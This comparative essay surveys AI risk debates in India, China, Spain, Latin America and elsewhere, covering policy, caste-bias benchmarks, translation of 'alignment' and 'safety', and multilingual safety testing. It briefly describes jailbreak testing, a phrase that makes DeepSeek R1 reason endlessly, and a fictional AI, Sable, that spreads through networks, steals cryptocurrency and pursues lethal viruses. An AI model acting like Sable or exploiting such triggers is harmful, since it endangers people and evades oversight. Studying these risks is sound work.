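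Muslims generally hold that God gives human beings their souls, which makes it hard to accept that a machine could have one. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had granted citizenship to a robot named Sophia, but this was publicity for an investment conference and had no basis in Islamic law. AbuTaleb and colleagues base their case against machine muftis on accountability, not on what a mind is made of. A being can also deserve protection without being accountable. Muhammad taught that a woman went to hell for starving a cat, an animal not thought to be answerable to God. On that precedent, a machine that could suffer might have a claim to decent treatment without being a legal person, but someone would first have to show that it could suffer.

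## India: policy, fairness research and philosophical traditions, 2018 to 2026

The Indian government often gives its AI policies Sanskrit labels. Its governance guidelines have seven *sutras*, or aphorisms, and the summit it hosted in February 2026 had seven *chakras*, or wheels. The policies themselves draw much more on economic planning than on Indian philosophy, which other writers have applied to AI in more detail.

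### From "AI for All" to the guidelines

NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published a discussion paper on AI strategy on 4 June 2018. The paper gave priority to healthcare, agriculture, education, cities and transport, according to SFLC.in's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. NITI Aayog hoped to spread AI's benefits within India, under the slogan "AI for All", and then offer the results to other developing countries. The paper discussed ethics, privacy and security, but catastrophic risk was not among its main subjects. In a critique titled *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, found it worrying that the strategy left out defence, since India was chairing the United Nations' expert talks on autonomous weapons that year.

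The government then wavered over regulation. In April 2023 it told Parliament it was not considering an AI law, but at about the same time its IT ministry published a blueprint for a digital law that would cover high-risk AI (Carnegie India, 2024). In March 2024 the ministry told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable models, then dropped the requirement two weeks later.

In January 2025 the Indian government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute, a network of universities and other partners that does research, drafts standards and tests AI systems but cannot block their release. The government's first grants for "safe and trusted AI" went to subjects such as bias, privacy and removing the influence of specific data from trained models, which are only distantly related to catastrophic risk.

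The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) go further, listing loss of control as one of six classes of risk, alongside malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks and threats to national security. The drafting committee feared that AI systems might invent covert ways of communicating with one another. It wanted humans to review critical decisions, and automatic circuit breakers where systems act too fast for human review, as in stock trading. But it described the harm from loss of control as disruption of "public order and safety", a much less severe outcome than extinction.

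The committee saw no need for a separate AI law and relied mostly on voluntary measures. Read literally, one of its sutras, "Innovation over Restraint", applies only when all other things are equal. A chance of catastrophe would make them unequal, so the sutra is less opposed to Jonas's rule about the bad prognosis than its title suggests.

The committee's view of evidence is a bigger obstacle. It wanted India to assess risks from empirical evidence of harm, partly by keeping a national database of AI incidents. This is sensible for faked videos or biased hiring, which happen often, but an incident database can't cover a catastrophe that has never happened. The committee also recommended foresight research and scenario planning, which could fill the gap, but nobody is required to act on the results. In December the government's Press Information Bureau (2025) stated that the guidelines do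 not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI. Without a new law, that depends on what regulators can already forbid.

### The summit of February 2026

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi was the fourth in the series that began in Britain, and the first in a developing country. The French had already replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's name. Abhishek Singh, who runs the government's IndiaAI Mission and helped organise the summit, explained the new emphasis in Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*. He wanted to discuss how AI could empower people, to promote India as a supplier of AI services, and to give poorer countries access to computing power, data and algorithms. He accepted that the risks remained, but said "over the last two years, the worst has not come true".

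That is a poor reason to move on, because people who worry about catastrophe expect it from systems more capable than those of 2023. A week before Transformer's article came out, both OpenAI and Anthropic had said they were no longer sure that their newest models were free of serious risks. Singh's case for discussing access is much better, because most governments at the summit had no prospect of building such models themselves.

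Fortune (2026) counted 88 endorsements when the New Delhi Declaration came out, two days after the leaders met. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. It includes the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris, as well as China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, but not Nigeria or South Africa.

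Many rivals were able to sign the declaration because it commits them to very little. They "take note" of several voluntary charters and platforms. CEPA, an American think tank, found that the declaration never uses the words "risk" or "safety". India had signed the 2023 declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The closest the 2026 text comes to this is a remark that understanding AI's "potential security aspects" remains important.

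### Whose problem is extinction?

Some Indians regard extinction risk as a concern of rich countries, since India has more urgent problems and American and Chinese companies build the most capable models. Lucia Velasco, a researcher at Oxford, asked in Transformer's article why an AI superpower would discuss national security with a country that has no such models. Safety rules could also keep latecomers out. India's precedent is the 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which let five countries keep their weapons. India refused to join and later faced decades of restrictions on importing technology. A treaty that capped the training of large models might look much the same to the Indian government.

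Others want India to help write the rules. *The 2026 Impact Summit Could Become the Bretton Woods of AI*, an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper *Mint*, compared the summit with the 1944 conference that created the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Although India attended that conference too, the Americans got most of what they wanted. But India now has some bargaining power. By December 2025 it was ChatGPT's largest market, with 73 million daily users (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, *RupeeBias*, 2026).

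The second side has the better argument, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill Indians no matter who caused it. The first side is right that India has no reason to accept rules that would keep it in its current position. The ozone treaty is a possible model for satisfying both sides. India stayed out in 1987 and joined in 1992, after richer countries had agreed to help pay for replacing the harmful chemicals. India could similarly offer to support limits on dangerous AI in return for access to safe systems.

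### Fairness without reliable data

Indian research on AI's present harms is more developed than its research on catastrophe. Much of it builds on *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021). The Google team interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers with 10 to 30 years' experience with marginalised communities or social justice. They grouped the answers by theme and compared them with news reports, policy documents and AI systems already in use.

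Their interviewees doubted that Indian data represent Indians. Half the population then had no internet access, and those left out were mainly women, rural people and Adivasis, India's indigenous peoples. Women often borrow phones, so a phone's records may mix several people. Some women took out loans in the names of male relatives and repaid them, which gave the men the good credit history. Several interviewees feared that safety apps, filled in mostly by middle-class users, marked Muslim and Dalit neighbourhoods as dangerous. (Dalits are the people at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, whom others used to call untouchable.)

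Deleting caste from the data does not solve the problem of caste bias, because a person's surname, occupation or language can reveal their caste. Recourse is also poor when a central server stops a family's welfare payments. The family may not know what went wrong or where to complain, whereas they knew whom to ask when a local official stopped the payments.

Interviews with experts can show that such problems exist, but not how common they are. The study's most distinctive proposal concerns reservations, the quotas that India's constitution allows for disadvantaged groups. Reservations differ from "equal opportunity", a common American measure that requires a program to select qualified people from every group at the same rate. Suppose 440 qualified people, 40 of them Dalits, apply for 220 government jobs. Equal opportunity would require the program to select half of the qualified Dalits,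 or 20 people, while a reservation would set aside a fixed share of the jobs for Dalits.

| Rule | Dalits hired | Others hired | Share of qualified Dalits hired | Share of qualified others hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 20 | 200 | 50% | 50% |
| 15% reservation | 33 | 187 | 82.5% | 46.75% |

The second row fails the American test, although India's central government reserves 15% of many posts in this way. Equal opportunity takes the number of qualified Dalits as given, while the quota is meant to make up for the exclusion that kept that number low. Auditors therefore have to make a political decision about whether to correct for that exclusion before they can measure fairness.

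### Measuring caste bias

Nair and colleagues put 39,150 prompts to nine models in 2026, asking for advice on salaries, pay rises and prices. They changed one detail at a time, such as the user's caste. If a model suggests 1,000,000 rupees to one person and 1,100,000 to an otherwise identical one, the gap is 100,000 divided by the average of the two amounts, or about 9.5%. The table gives the average gap between castes in English for five of the models. Consistency runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means a model always ranks the castes in the same order.

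| Model | Average caste gap | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.1% | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.5% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.4% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.4% | 0.10 |
| Sarvam 105B | 38.3% | 0.09 (may be chance) |

Sarvam 105B, the only Indian model of the five, had the largest caste gap, but this may partly reflect erratic answers. The gap counts differences in either direction, so a model with inconsistent answers scores badly even if it favours no group. Sarvam's gaps for religion and region were about as large, which also suggests instability. Claude's smaller gap is better evidence of prejudice because it ranked castes more consistently, though a user who gets a low figure loses money whether the cause is prejudice or instability.

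In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) replaced caste names with hints, such as the sacred thread worn by Brahmins, the highest caste. They then asked models questions that the text did not answer, so the right response was "unknown". On a scale from 0 (unbiased) to 1 (fully stereotyped), eight open-weight models averaged 0.60 for caste, the worst of six categories. Fairness instructions with five worked examples cut this to 0.23, while the scores for gender, region, religion and wealth fell to 0.04 or less. Without those instructions, two of the three closed models scored 0.23 and 0.15 for caste. Only ten people in India checked the caste hints, so some may signal caste less clearly than the researchers assumed.

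*Sima AIunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026) tested how models rate marriage profiles from the viewpoint of a bride or groom of a given caste. The models scored matches within a caste up to about 30% higher than matches between castes, and marked Dalits down further. These scores partly reflect Indian society, where about 5% of marriages cross caste lines, but a matchmaking service that used them would help keep such marriages rare.

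*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), however, tested four models on CVs that differed only in the name and found no significant overall effect of surnames from the constitutionally protected castes and tribes. One model scored two otherwise identical candidates 55 and 78, but large gaps also favoured the protected group. A surname is a weaker signal than a stated caste or a sacred thread, so this result doesn't really conflict with studies that used those signals. An employer who tests only surnames could easily miss caste bias.

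### Intelligence without awareness

Sāṃkhya, one of the oldest schools of Hindu philosophy, divides reality into matter and consciousness, and counts the mind as matter. One part of the mind organises sensory input, another marks it as "mine", and a third decides what to do, while consciousness only observes. Descartes, by contrast, attributed thinking to an immaterial soul. The Edinburgh philosopher Paul Schweizer has argued since the 1990s that the Sāṃkhya division fits a mechanical account of thought, because a machine could carry out all the mind's operations without consciousness.

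Such a machine could also claim things for itself and decide to resist being switched off. Sāṃkhya is therefore a better guide to AI risk than Jonas's view that machines cannot have purposes.

The classic objection comes from Shankara, a philosopher of about the eighth century. Sāṃkhya philosophers compared consciousness and matter to a lame man who can see, riding on a blind man who can walk. Shankara replied that the lame man gives directions, whereas consciousness as they described it does nothing. If consciousness does nothing, matter alone produces the sentence "I am conscious." A machine without a witnessing consciousness could then say it for the same reasons a person does, and nobody could tell the difference.

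Shankara's own school, Advaita Vedanta, holds that there is only one consciousness and that nothing produces it. Individual minds reflect it, as pots of water reflect one sun. (Buddhists reject both universal and individual selves.) Subhash Kak, a Kashmir-born computer scientist in Oklahoma who draws on Vedanta, argued in "The Limits to Machine Consciousness" (2021) that awareness cannot be computed, so machines can do only tasks that don't require it.

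Advaita gives Kak less support than it seems to. If, as Advaita holds, nothing produces consciousness, then brains do not produce it either, and Kak needs to explain why a brain can reflect it but a computer cannot. His limit on which tasks computers can do is also hard to apply in advance, because nobody has a reliable list of the tasks that need awareness.

### Duty and machinery

Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, applied the concept of dharma to alignment in "Decolonial AI Alignment" (2023). Dharma, in one of its main senses, is the duty that comes with a person's role. Varshney objected that companies train models on one set of values as if it held everywhere, and proposed letting communities adjust a model to duties that depend on context. For example, a hospital's assistant should keep secrets that a newspaper's assistant should help to publish.

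Indians have traditionally acquired many of their roles at birth. B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit lawyer who later led the drafting of India's constitution, attacked the Hindu scriptures for this in *Annihilation of Caste* (1936). A matchmaking program that faithfully followed a community's idea of duty might deliberately mark down Dalits. Hindu ethics also has duties that everyone shares, such as truthfulness and non-violence, and Varshney could give these priority, but then somebody would still have to choose values for every community.

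Mohandas Gandhi called machinery a great sin in *Hind Swaraj* (1909). He later explained that he objected to the craze for saving labour, which he said threw thousands out of work and made a few people rich. Wiener feared much the same from computers forty years after *Hind Swaraj*. Gandhi made an exception for the Singer sewing machine because it spared individuals drudgery.

Mukesh Ambani, India's richest man, is the best-known person to invoke Gandhi in the age of AI. In January 2019 he recalled Gandhi's struggle against colonial rule and called for a new movement against "data colonisation", so that Indians rather than foreign corporations would own the data on which AI depends. His company runs India's largest mobile network and would have gained from such a policy. The policy would have moved wealth from a few foreign owners to a few Indian ones, which was not what Gandhi wanted.

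Gandhi's test, whether a machine helps workers or replaces them, is useful but difficult to apply to AI. The same language model can help a village nurse write up her notes and put a call-centre worker out of a job. Even the sewing machine, which Gandhi approved of, took work from people who sewed by hand.

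## Translating AI risk: books, terms and the word "safety"

Indian officials and researchers hold much of their AI debate in English, so they could read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as soon as it came out. Most readers in Russia, Japan or Latin America had to wait for a translation, and translators had to find words for unfamiliar ideas such as alignment. The more familiar word "safety" is harder to translate, because in several languages the usual word for it also means security.

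### Bostrom's book abroad

Suhrkamp published *Superintelligenz*, Jan-Erik Strasser's German translation of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in 2014, the same year as the original. The Russian edition came out in 2015, according to LiveLib, a Russian site for readers. A readers' list of editions includes Spanish and Polish translations from 2016, and the catalogue of Japan's National Diet Library dates the Japanese edition to November 2017. The table translates the titles back into English.

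| Language | Year | Publisher | Title |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2014 | Suhrkamp | Superintelligence: Scenarios of a Coming Revolution |
| Chinese (mainland) | 2015 | CITIC Press | Superintelligence: Roadmap, Dangers and Countermeasures |
| Russian | 2015 | Mann, Ivanov i Ferber | Artificial Intelligence: Stages, Threats, Strategies |
| Spanish | 2016 | Teell | Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies |
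| Polish | 2016 | Helion | Superintelligence: Scenarios, Strategies, Threats |
| French | 2017 | Dunod | Superintelligence |
| Japanese | 2017 | Nikkei | Superintelligence: Transcendent AI and the Fate of Humanity |

The publisher affected what kind of book readers took Bostrom's book for. Suhrkamp is known for philosophy and literature, so Germans found Bostrom on the same shelves as Adorno and Habermas. The Russian publisher, Mann, Ivanov i Ferber, mostly sells business and self-help books, and the Japanese publisher belongs to a financial newspaper. The Russian title also drops the word "superintelligence", which blurs Bostrom's distinction between AI in general and machines far cleverer than people. A Taiwanese bookseller's page for Bostrom's English paperback (2016) lists a local translation with "the best answer to AI risk" in its subtitle, although Bostrom spent much of the book explaining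 why the obvious answers fail.

Dunod's description of the French edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* cites Asimov's three laws of robotics in support of controlling AI, although Asimov's stories are largely about how the laws go wrong. Dunod also quotes *Le Monde* on Bostrom's search for technical ways to avoid the worst, and a psychology magazine that found the book exciting. These quotations are poor evidence of how French critics received the book, because the publisher chose them.

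The publication dates limit how much the translations can explain. Takaichi proposed her principle of controllability at Takamatsu nineteen months before the Japanese edition came out, so the translation can't have prompted it, though her officials may have read the original. Getting the book early doesn't seem to have alarmed the general public either. Germans had it first, but in Pew's 2025 survey they were much less worried about AI than Italians, whose edition followed in about 2018.

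### Volunteers and other books

Commercial publishers paid for most of these translations, but in Russia many readers paid too. Volunteers translated Yudkowsky's essays and put them online, and Alexey Turchin translated some of his work on AI risk. Yudkowsky also wrote a long novel in which Harry Potter learns to think like a scientist. In 2018 Mikhail Samin, a Russian activist, asked the public for about 1.1 million roubles to print the Russian translation. More than 7,000 people gave 11.4 million, enough for 21,000 copies. The novel isn't about AI, but it introduced Yudkowsky to people who wouldn't have read a book about AI.

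Other English-language books were translated after Bostrom's. In 2018 Dunod published *La vie 3.0*, Julien Bambaggi's French translation of a book by the Swedish-American physicist Max Tegmark, a year after the original. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *New Translations of Human Compatible* (2021) lists Turkish, Korean, Japanese and Ukrainian editions of a 2019 book on controlling AI by the center's founder, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell. The title of Lee Han-eum's Korean translation means roughly "How Shall We Make AI That Coexists with Humans?", and Nobuhiko Matsui's Japanese version is called "AI: A New Birth". Publishers choose titles to sell books, so the similarity of these two to Yamakawa's plans for symbiosis is weak evidence of how Koreans and Japanese think.

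### Yudkowsky and Soares in Spanish and German

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. Soares runs the Californian research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. The original came out on 16 September 2025, and Ediciones Destino published the Spanish edition, *Si alguien la crea, todos moriremos*, on 4 March 2026.

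Destino's later publicity for Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes some unusually lukewarm praise. The Spanish journalist Marta Peirano calls the book very interesting even for those who disagree with its conclusion. Another reader says it is wrong to predict human extinction but right about the challenge. The American publisher had similarly printed a retired general's doubts about extinction next to Tegmark's verdict that the book was the most important of the decade, so the Spanish quotations don't show that Spaniards are more sceptical than Americans.

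Droemer, in Munich, publishes the German edition. In *Maschine gegen Mensch*, a review for Germany's Catholic news agency, Linß (2026) finds the book's argument plausible. She describes its invented AI system, Sable, which spreads through company networks, steals cryptocurrency to pay for chips and finally sets off research into lethal viruses. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only that Sable have intentions, not that it be conscious. Linß suspects that AI companies warn about danger mainly for business reasons, but she still thinks the problem is unsolved. She doubts that the United States, Britain, China and Russia will soon agree to stop, as Yudkowsky and Soares want.

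Spanish-language critics were more hostile to the general idea. In *Llevamos años oyendo que una superinteligencia podría matarnos a todos*, an article for the technology site Xataka, Pastor (2026) responds to a warning by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. Pastor sees a vast difference between saying that a superintelligence could kill everyone and saying that it will. This is a good objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that it will. It has less force against Jonas, who thought the possibility of catastrophe was reason enough for caution.

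Antonio Diéguez, a philosopher of science in Málaga, thinks the real danger is the elite that controls AI. In *Contener a Silicon Valley y otros empeños difíciles*, Diéguez (2026) argues that this elite stirs up fear of the apocalypse so that governments will leave it unregulated. Ganascia made a similar accusation in France. The accusation doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to stop the race to superintelligence.

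In *Claude, ¿vas a matarnos a todos?* (Claude, are you going to kill us all?), published in *Letras Libres* like Diéguez's piece, Fonseca (2026) sides with neither the prophets nor those who dismiss them. Fonseca thinks the problem is that people know nothing about AI, which could be a reason for precaution as easily as for calm.

### Groups in Spain and Latin America

The best-known Spanish-speaking group is the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (Global Catastrophic Risks Observatory), which advises governments on AI, pandemics and other large disasters. Its researchers have studied how Spain should manage AI risks under European law, and how Argentina could feed its people if a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption dimmed the sun. A student group in Buenos Aires runs courses on AI safety. In 2022, Condor Camp began recruiting Brazilian students to work on catastrophic risks.

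Most of these groups took their vocabulary from effective altruism, the movement they grew out of, which is mainly English-language and tries to find how to do the most good with limited money. The Argentine study is more of a local contribution, because a food exporter in the southern hemisphere would matter a great deal after a war in the northern hemisphere.

Other Latin American researchers had different concerns. In March 2023, at a machine-learning meeting in Uruguay, they signed the Montevideo Declaration, which mostly addresses AI's social effects and the region's dependence on technology made elsewhere. They signed it shortly before the American open letter calling for a pause, so it can't have been a response to that letter.

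### What "alignment" becomes in other languages

Bostrom's early translators had an easier task because in 2014 he wrote mainly about "the control problem", but even that phrase can mislead in translation. In French, *contrôle* often means a check, as at passport control, so *le problème du contrôle* can sound like a problem of inspection. Russian *kontrol'* has the same difficulty. Soviet authors translated the "control" in Wiener's definition of cybernetics as *upravlenie*, which means steering or management.

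"Alignment" became the usual term later, and translators have handled it in several ways.

| Language | Usual rendering | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | *duiqi* (对齐) | Making edges level, as with the margins of a text |
| German | *Ausrichtung*, or the English word | Pointing something in a direction |
| Spanish | *alineamiento*, *alineación* | *Alineación* is also a football team's line-up |
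| Russian | *vyravnivanie* or *soglasovanie* | Levelling, or getting everyone's agreement |
| Korean | *jeongnyeol* (정렬) | Programmers use it for sorting a list |
| Japanese | *araimento* (アライメント) | Almost nothing, unless one adjusts car wheels |

The differences could mislead people slightly, because nobody can yet look at a model and see what its goals are, the way anyone can see whether a margin is straight. *Soglasovanie*, which is also the ordinary Russian word for collecting official approvals, is better in one respect, since it raises the question of who has to agree.

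Linß keeps the English term and explains it as the question of how to direct AI *im Sinne des Menschen*, which can mean "as people intend" or "in people's interests". These meanings conflict whenever somebody wants something harmful, and an author writing in English would have to choose between them.

A Chinese government research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), lists failures of value alignment among the unknown risks of more capable models. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates the phrase as "value alignment lapses". The Chinese word for "lapses", *shixiao*, is the word engineers use for a part that has stopped working. It suggests that the model was once aligned, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares fear that nobody will ever align a superintelligence.

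### One word for safety and security

Ordinary Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish each use one word for both safety and security. In English, a bridge that collapses in a storm is unsafe, while one that saboteurs can easily blow up is insecure.

| Language | Safety | Security | How specialists tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | *anquan* (安全) | *anquan* (安全) | Nuclear officials use *anbao* (安保) for security |
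| French, in aviation | *sécurité* | *sûreté* | By using two words |
| French, in nuclear work | *sûreté* | *sécurité* | By using the same two words the other way round |
| German | *Sicherheit* | *Sicherheit* | Compounds such as *Betriebssicherheit* (operational safety) |
| Russian | *bezopasnost* | *bezopasnost* | Nuclear officials call security "physical" *bezopasnost* |
| Spanish | *seguridad* | *seguridad* | Nuclear officials add "technological" or "physical" |
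| Japanese | *anzen* (安全) | *sekyuriti* (セキュリティ) | National security is *anzen hoshō* |
| Korean | *anjeon* (안전) | *boan* (보안) | National security is *anbo* |

A French engineer who moves from an airport to a nuclear power station therefore has to swap the meanings of *sûreté* and *sécurité*. French law also defines nuclear *sécurité* broadly enough to include *sûreté*. Computer specialists use *sécurité* for protection against hackers, which adds to the ambiguity in the names of INESIA and CeSIA.

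*Sicherheit* has a third meaning, certainty. Linß writes that, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, the machines' takeover will come *mit Sicherheit*. She means that it is certain, though the phrase could be translated word for word as "with safety".

Japanese *anzen* uses the same two characters as Chinese *anquan*, but its meaning is much closer to "safety" alone. A Japanese reader who recognises the characters in a Chinese document may therefore miss that they also mean "security". Korean *anjeon* comes from the same characters, but Koreans normally write it in their own alphabet.

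### One Chinese sentence, two policies

In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee included this sentence in a long decision on reform: 加强网络安全体制建设,建立人工智能安全监管制度. It can be translated in two ways:

- "Strengthen the cybersecurity system and establish a system for supervising AI *safety*."
- "Strengthen the cybersecurity system and establish a system for supervising AI *security*."

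Under the safety version, supervisors would check whether a medical chatbot recommends dangerous doses, or whether a model resists being shut down. Under the security version, they would protect models from thieves and foreign spies and stop people from using AI against the state. A poem on Taiwanese independence would matter a great deal to them under the security version but not under the safety version, since the Chinese authorities count political stability as part of national security.

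The context doesn't settle which translation is right. *Anquan* appears twice in the sentence, and the first use plainly means security, because *wangluo anquan* is the standard term for cybersecurity. But the sentence comes from a passage on public safety in a chapter on national security. The official English version uses "cybersecurity" in the first half and "safety" in the second. Ding writes "safety/security" every time, which is accurate but leaves his readers with the same ambiguity as the Chinese text.

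### Does the ambiguity mislead foreigners?

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, a word that can mean either "safety" or "security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw a surprising consensus between Chinese and foreign developers on safeguards. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, replied that ten of the companies had also contributed to a government standard listing 31 "main *anquan* risks". The list begins with breaches of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity.

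He also tested three Chinese chatbots by asking, in English, for programmes that help preserve Uyghur culture. The answers from Zhipu's and DeepSeek's chatbots included no programmes, only praise for the government's efforts. Alibaba's answer included some programmes but added government-sponsored ones. A foreigner who read only the English version of the pledge would not expect a company to count such evasive answers as safety.

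Colville's evidence shows that *anquan* covers censorship, but doesn't rule out other meanings. A company can block questions about Taiwan and also test whether its model helps people build weapons. CAICT's own *anquan* tests, launched in April 2024, included models' "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", which are close to Bostrom's concerns. Matt Sheehan, also at Carnegie, argues that Chinese policy documents have begun to use *anquan* for risks that worry people abroad, including existential ones.

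Chinese officials may also be joining the two ideas on purpose. Since 2014 Xi Jinping has promoted a "holistic" view of national security that includes politics, the economy, technology and the environment, among other areas. CAICT's evaluations are similarly broad. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, they cover coding models, development platforms, smartphones, automated security tools and infrastructure, all under the heading of *anquan*.

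Treating safety and security as one idea makes technical sense in some cases. Researchers at Peking University found that the harmless-looking phrase "The distance between two paths in a tree" could make DeepSeek's R1 model reason endlessly. The same fix would protect against a student typing the phrase by accident while doing homework and an attacker sending it ten thousand times to overload the company's computers. European officials also combined the two ideas in the "Safety and Security" chapter of their code of practice for AI companies.

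Officials may deliberately combine safety and security in the word *anquan*, and foreigners may still misunderstand them, particularly if they assume that an agreement about *anquan* is an agreement about safety in their own sense. The practical remedy is to name the danger, as in "Both sides will test whether models can help make a virus", which is hard to mistranslate in any of these languages.

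### From "safety" to "security" in English

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. This was partly a change of emphasis, since the institute had studied weapons and cyberattacks from the start. The ordinary Spanish and German words for "safety" also mean "security", so a translator who used them would give the institute the same name before and after.

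Its international partners also dropped "safety" from the name of their network. The group of AI safety institutes that grew out of the Seoul summit is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which should be easier to translate.

### Testing models in ten languages

Members of the network have also examined whether safeguards still work in other languages. *All Languages Matter* (2023), the first benchmark for testing this, had already found that widely used models gave more unsafe answers in other languages than in English. A better prompt cut ChatGPT's unsafe answers to non-English questions by 42%, so the gap could be reduced. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024) found large differences among five languages, but relied on another AI model to score the answers.

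*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a test led by Singapore's institute, with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, Britain, France, Kenya and the EU. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts from English and gave them to two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts asked for help with violent crime, other crime, breaches of privacy and theft of intellectual property, or tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions (jailbreaking). A third model judged the answers, and human speakers of each language then checked its judgments.

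On average, people accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages did slightly worse than English, but all stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points of it. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, English did worse than the other languages. The English answers often began with a warning and then gave the information anyway.

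The automated judge wrongly accepted this kind of answer. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the sample would need and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted the answer because of the advice, but the human rejected it because the details encouraged the test.

The judge and humans disagreed on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, compared with 6.7% to 10.6% in Korean, French, Farsi and Mandarin, and 5% or less in the other four languages. The disagreement in Japanese and Telugu is as large as the biggest gaps between English and the other languages, so an automated test could show a difference in safety that comes from the judge, or miss a real one. This also makes the scores in *LLMs Lost in Translation* less certain.

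The joint test has limits. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Vij and colleagues based the results on one run per language, and most languages had few human checkers. The choice of languages also reflects who took part. The test covered Mandarin and Telugu, although neither China nor India took part, and it left out Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Hindi.

Translation sometimes changed the question too. One prompt invited the models to infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team, which judged the Cantonese answers as they applied to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in that country in 2016, so a model that helped would have done nothing wrong. In Telugu, a question about somebody's parents in Yokohama produced a mixture of Telugu and English about Reykjavik and the actress Reese Witherspoon. It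 would be odd to call that answer safe, even though it didn't help anybody invade anyone's privacy.

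## Chinese debates on AI risk and the building of safety institutions, 2016 to 2026

The Chinese study of control began decades before the Chinese debate about AI. Qian Xuesen, a rocket engineer, published *Engineering Cybernetics* in the United States in 1954, while the American government was refusing to let him leave. He returned to China the next year, and he and his followers applied methods of control to missiles and later to social planning. Warnings about machines pursuing their own goals became common in China only after AlphaGo's victories.

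### Early warnings

The Chinese government's AI plan of July 2017 called for world leadership in AI, and for initial laws, ethical norms and a way to assess and control AI's risks by 2025. It listed "robot alienation" among the problems that countries should study together, without defining the phrase. The phrase sounds odd in English, but in Marxist writing alienation happens when something people have made becomes a power over them, so it is a fairly good name for loss of control.

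Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher in Nanjing, went further in January 2018, arguing in a magazine for Chinese computer scientists that nobody should try to build strong AI, even if it is possible. By strong AI he meant machines with minds, which would have their own interests and no reason to serve people. Searle coined the term, so at least part of Zhou's vocabulary came from English. Zhou's rule would be hard to apply, because researchers who only want better tools may build strong AI by accident. The rule has also lost much of its support in industry. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI company, openly aims to build general AI, meaning systems that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

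In the same year, the philosopher Zhao Tingyang distinguished near-term worries, such as unemployment, from the distant worry that a machine might reflect on its own rules and change them. He thought that giving such a machine human desires and values would make it more dangerous, since people with them have done so much harm. Zhao used the fashionable word "singularity", which came from English, but his objection to giving machines human values contradicts the usual aim of alignment and is the part of his argument most likely to be original.

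The Beijing AI Principles of May 2019 have clearer foreign connections. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence issued them with leading universities and companies, and their best-known advocate was Zeng Yi, who studies brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The last of the 15 principles calls for continuing research on the risks of general AI and superintelligence, a subject the Montréal Declaration had left out five months before. Zeng knew the obvious model, the Asilomar principles, because he and two colleagues had recently included them in an English-language paper comparing dozens of sets of AI principles.

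In 2021 Liu Yuqing, Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and colleagues published a paper on the dangers of general AI in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. They traced the dangers to uninterpretable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and uncontrollable machine consciousness. They advised developers to select a system's motivations and give it human values, nearly the opposite of Zhao's advice. This part of the paper almost certainly borrows from Bostrom, since "motivation selection" is his term and his book had been on sale in Chinese for six years. Gao had lectured the Party's top leaders on AI in 2018, so his involvement suggests that such ideas were respectable in China well before the extinction statement of 2023.

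### The experts get an institute

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces how a small group of experts brought these concerns into policy. An early success came in 2021, when the science ministry published ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control at all times. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, chaired the advisory body that wrote them. But the binding rules for companies over the next two years covered recommendation software, deepfake labels and politically sensitive chatbot answers.

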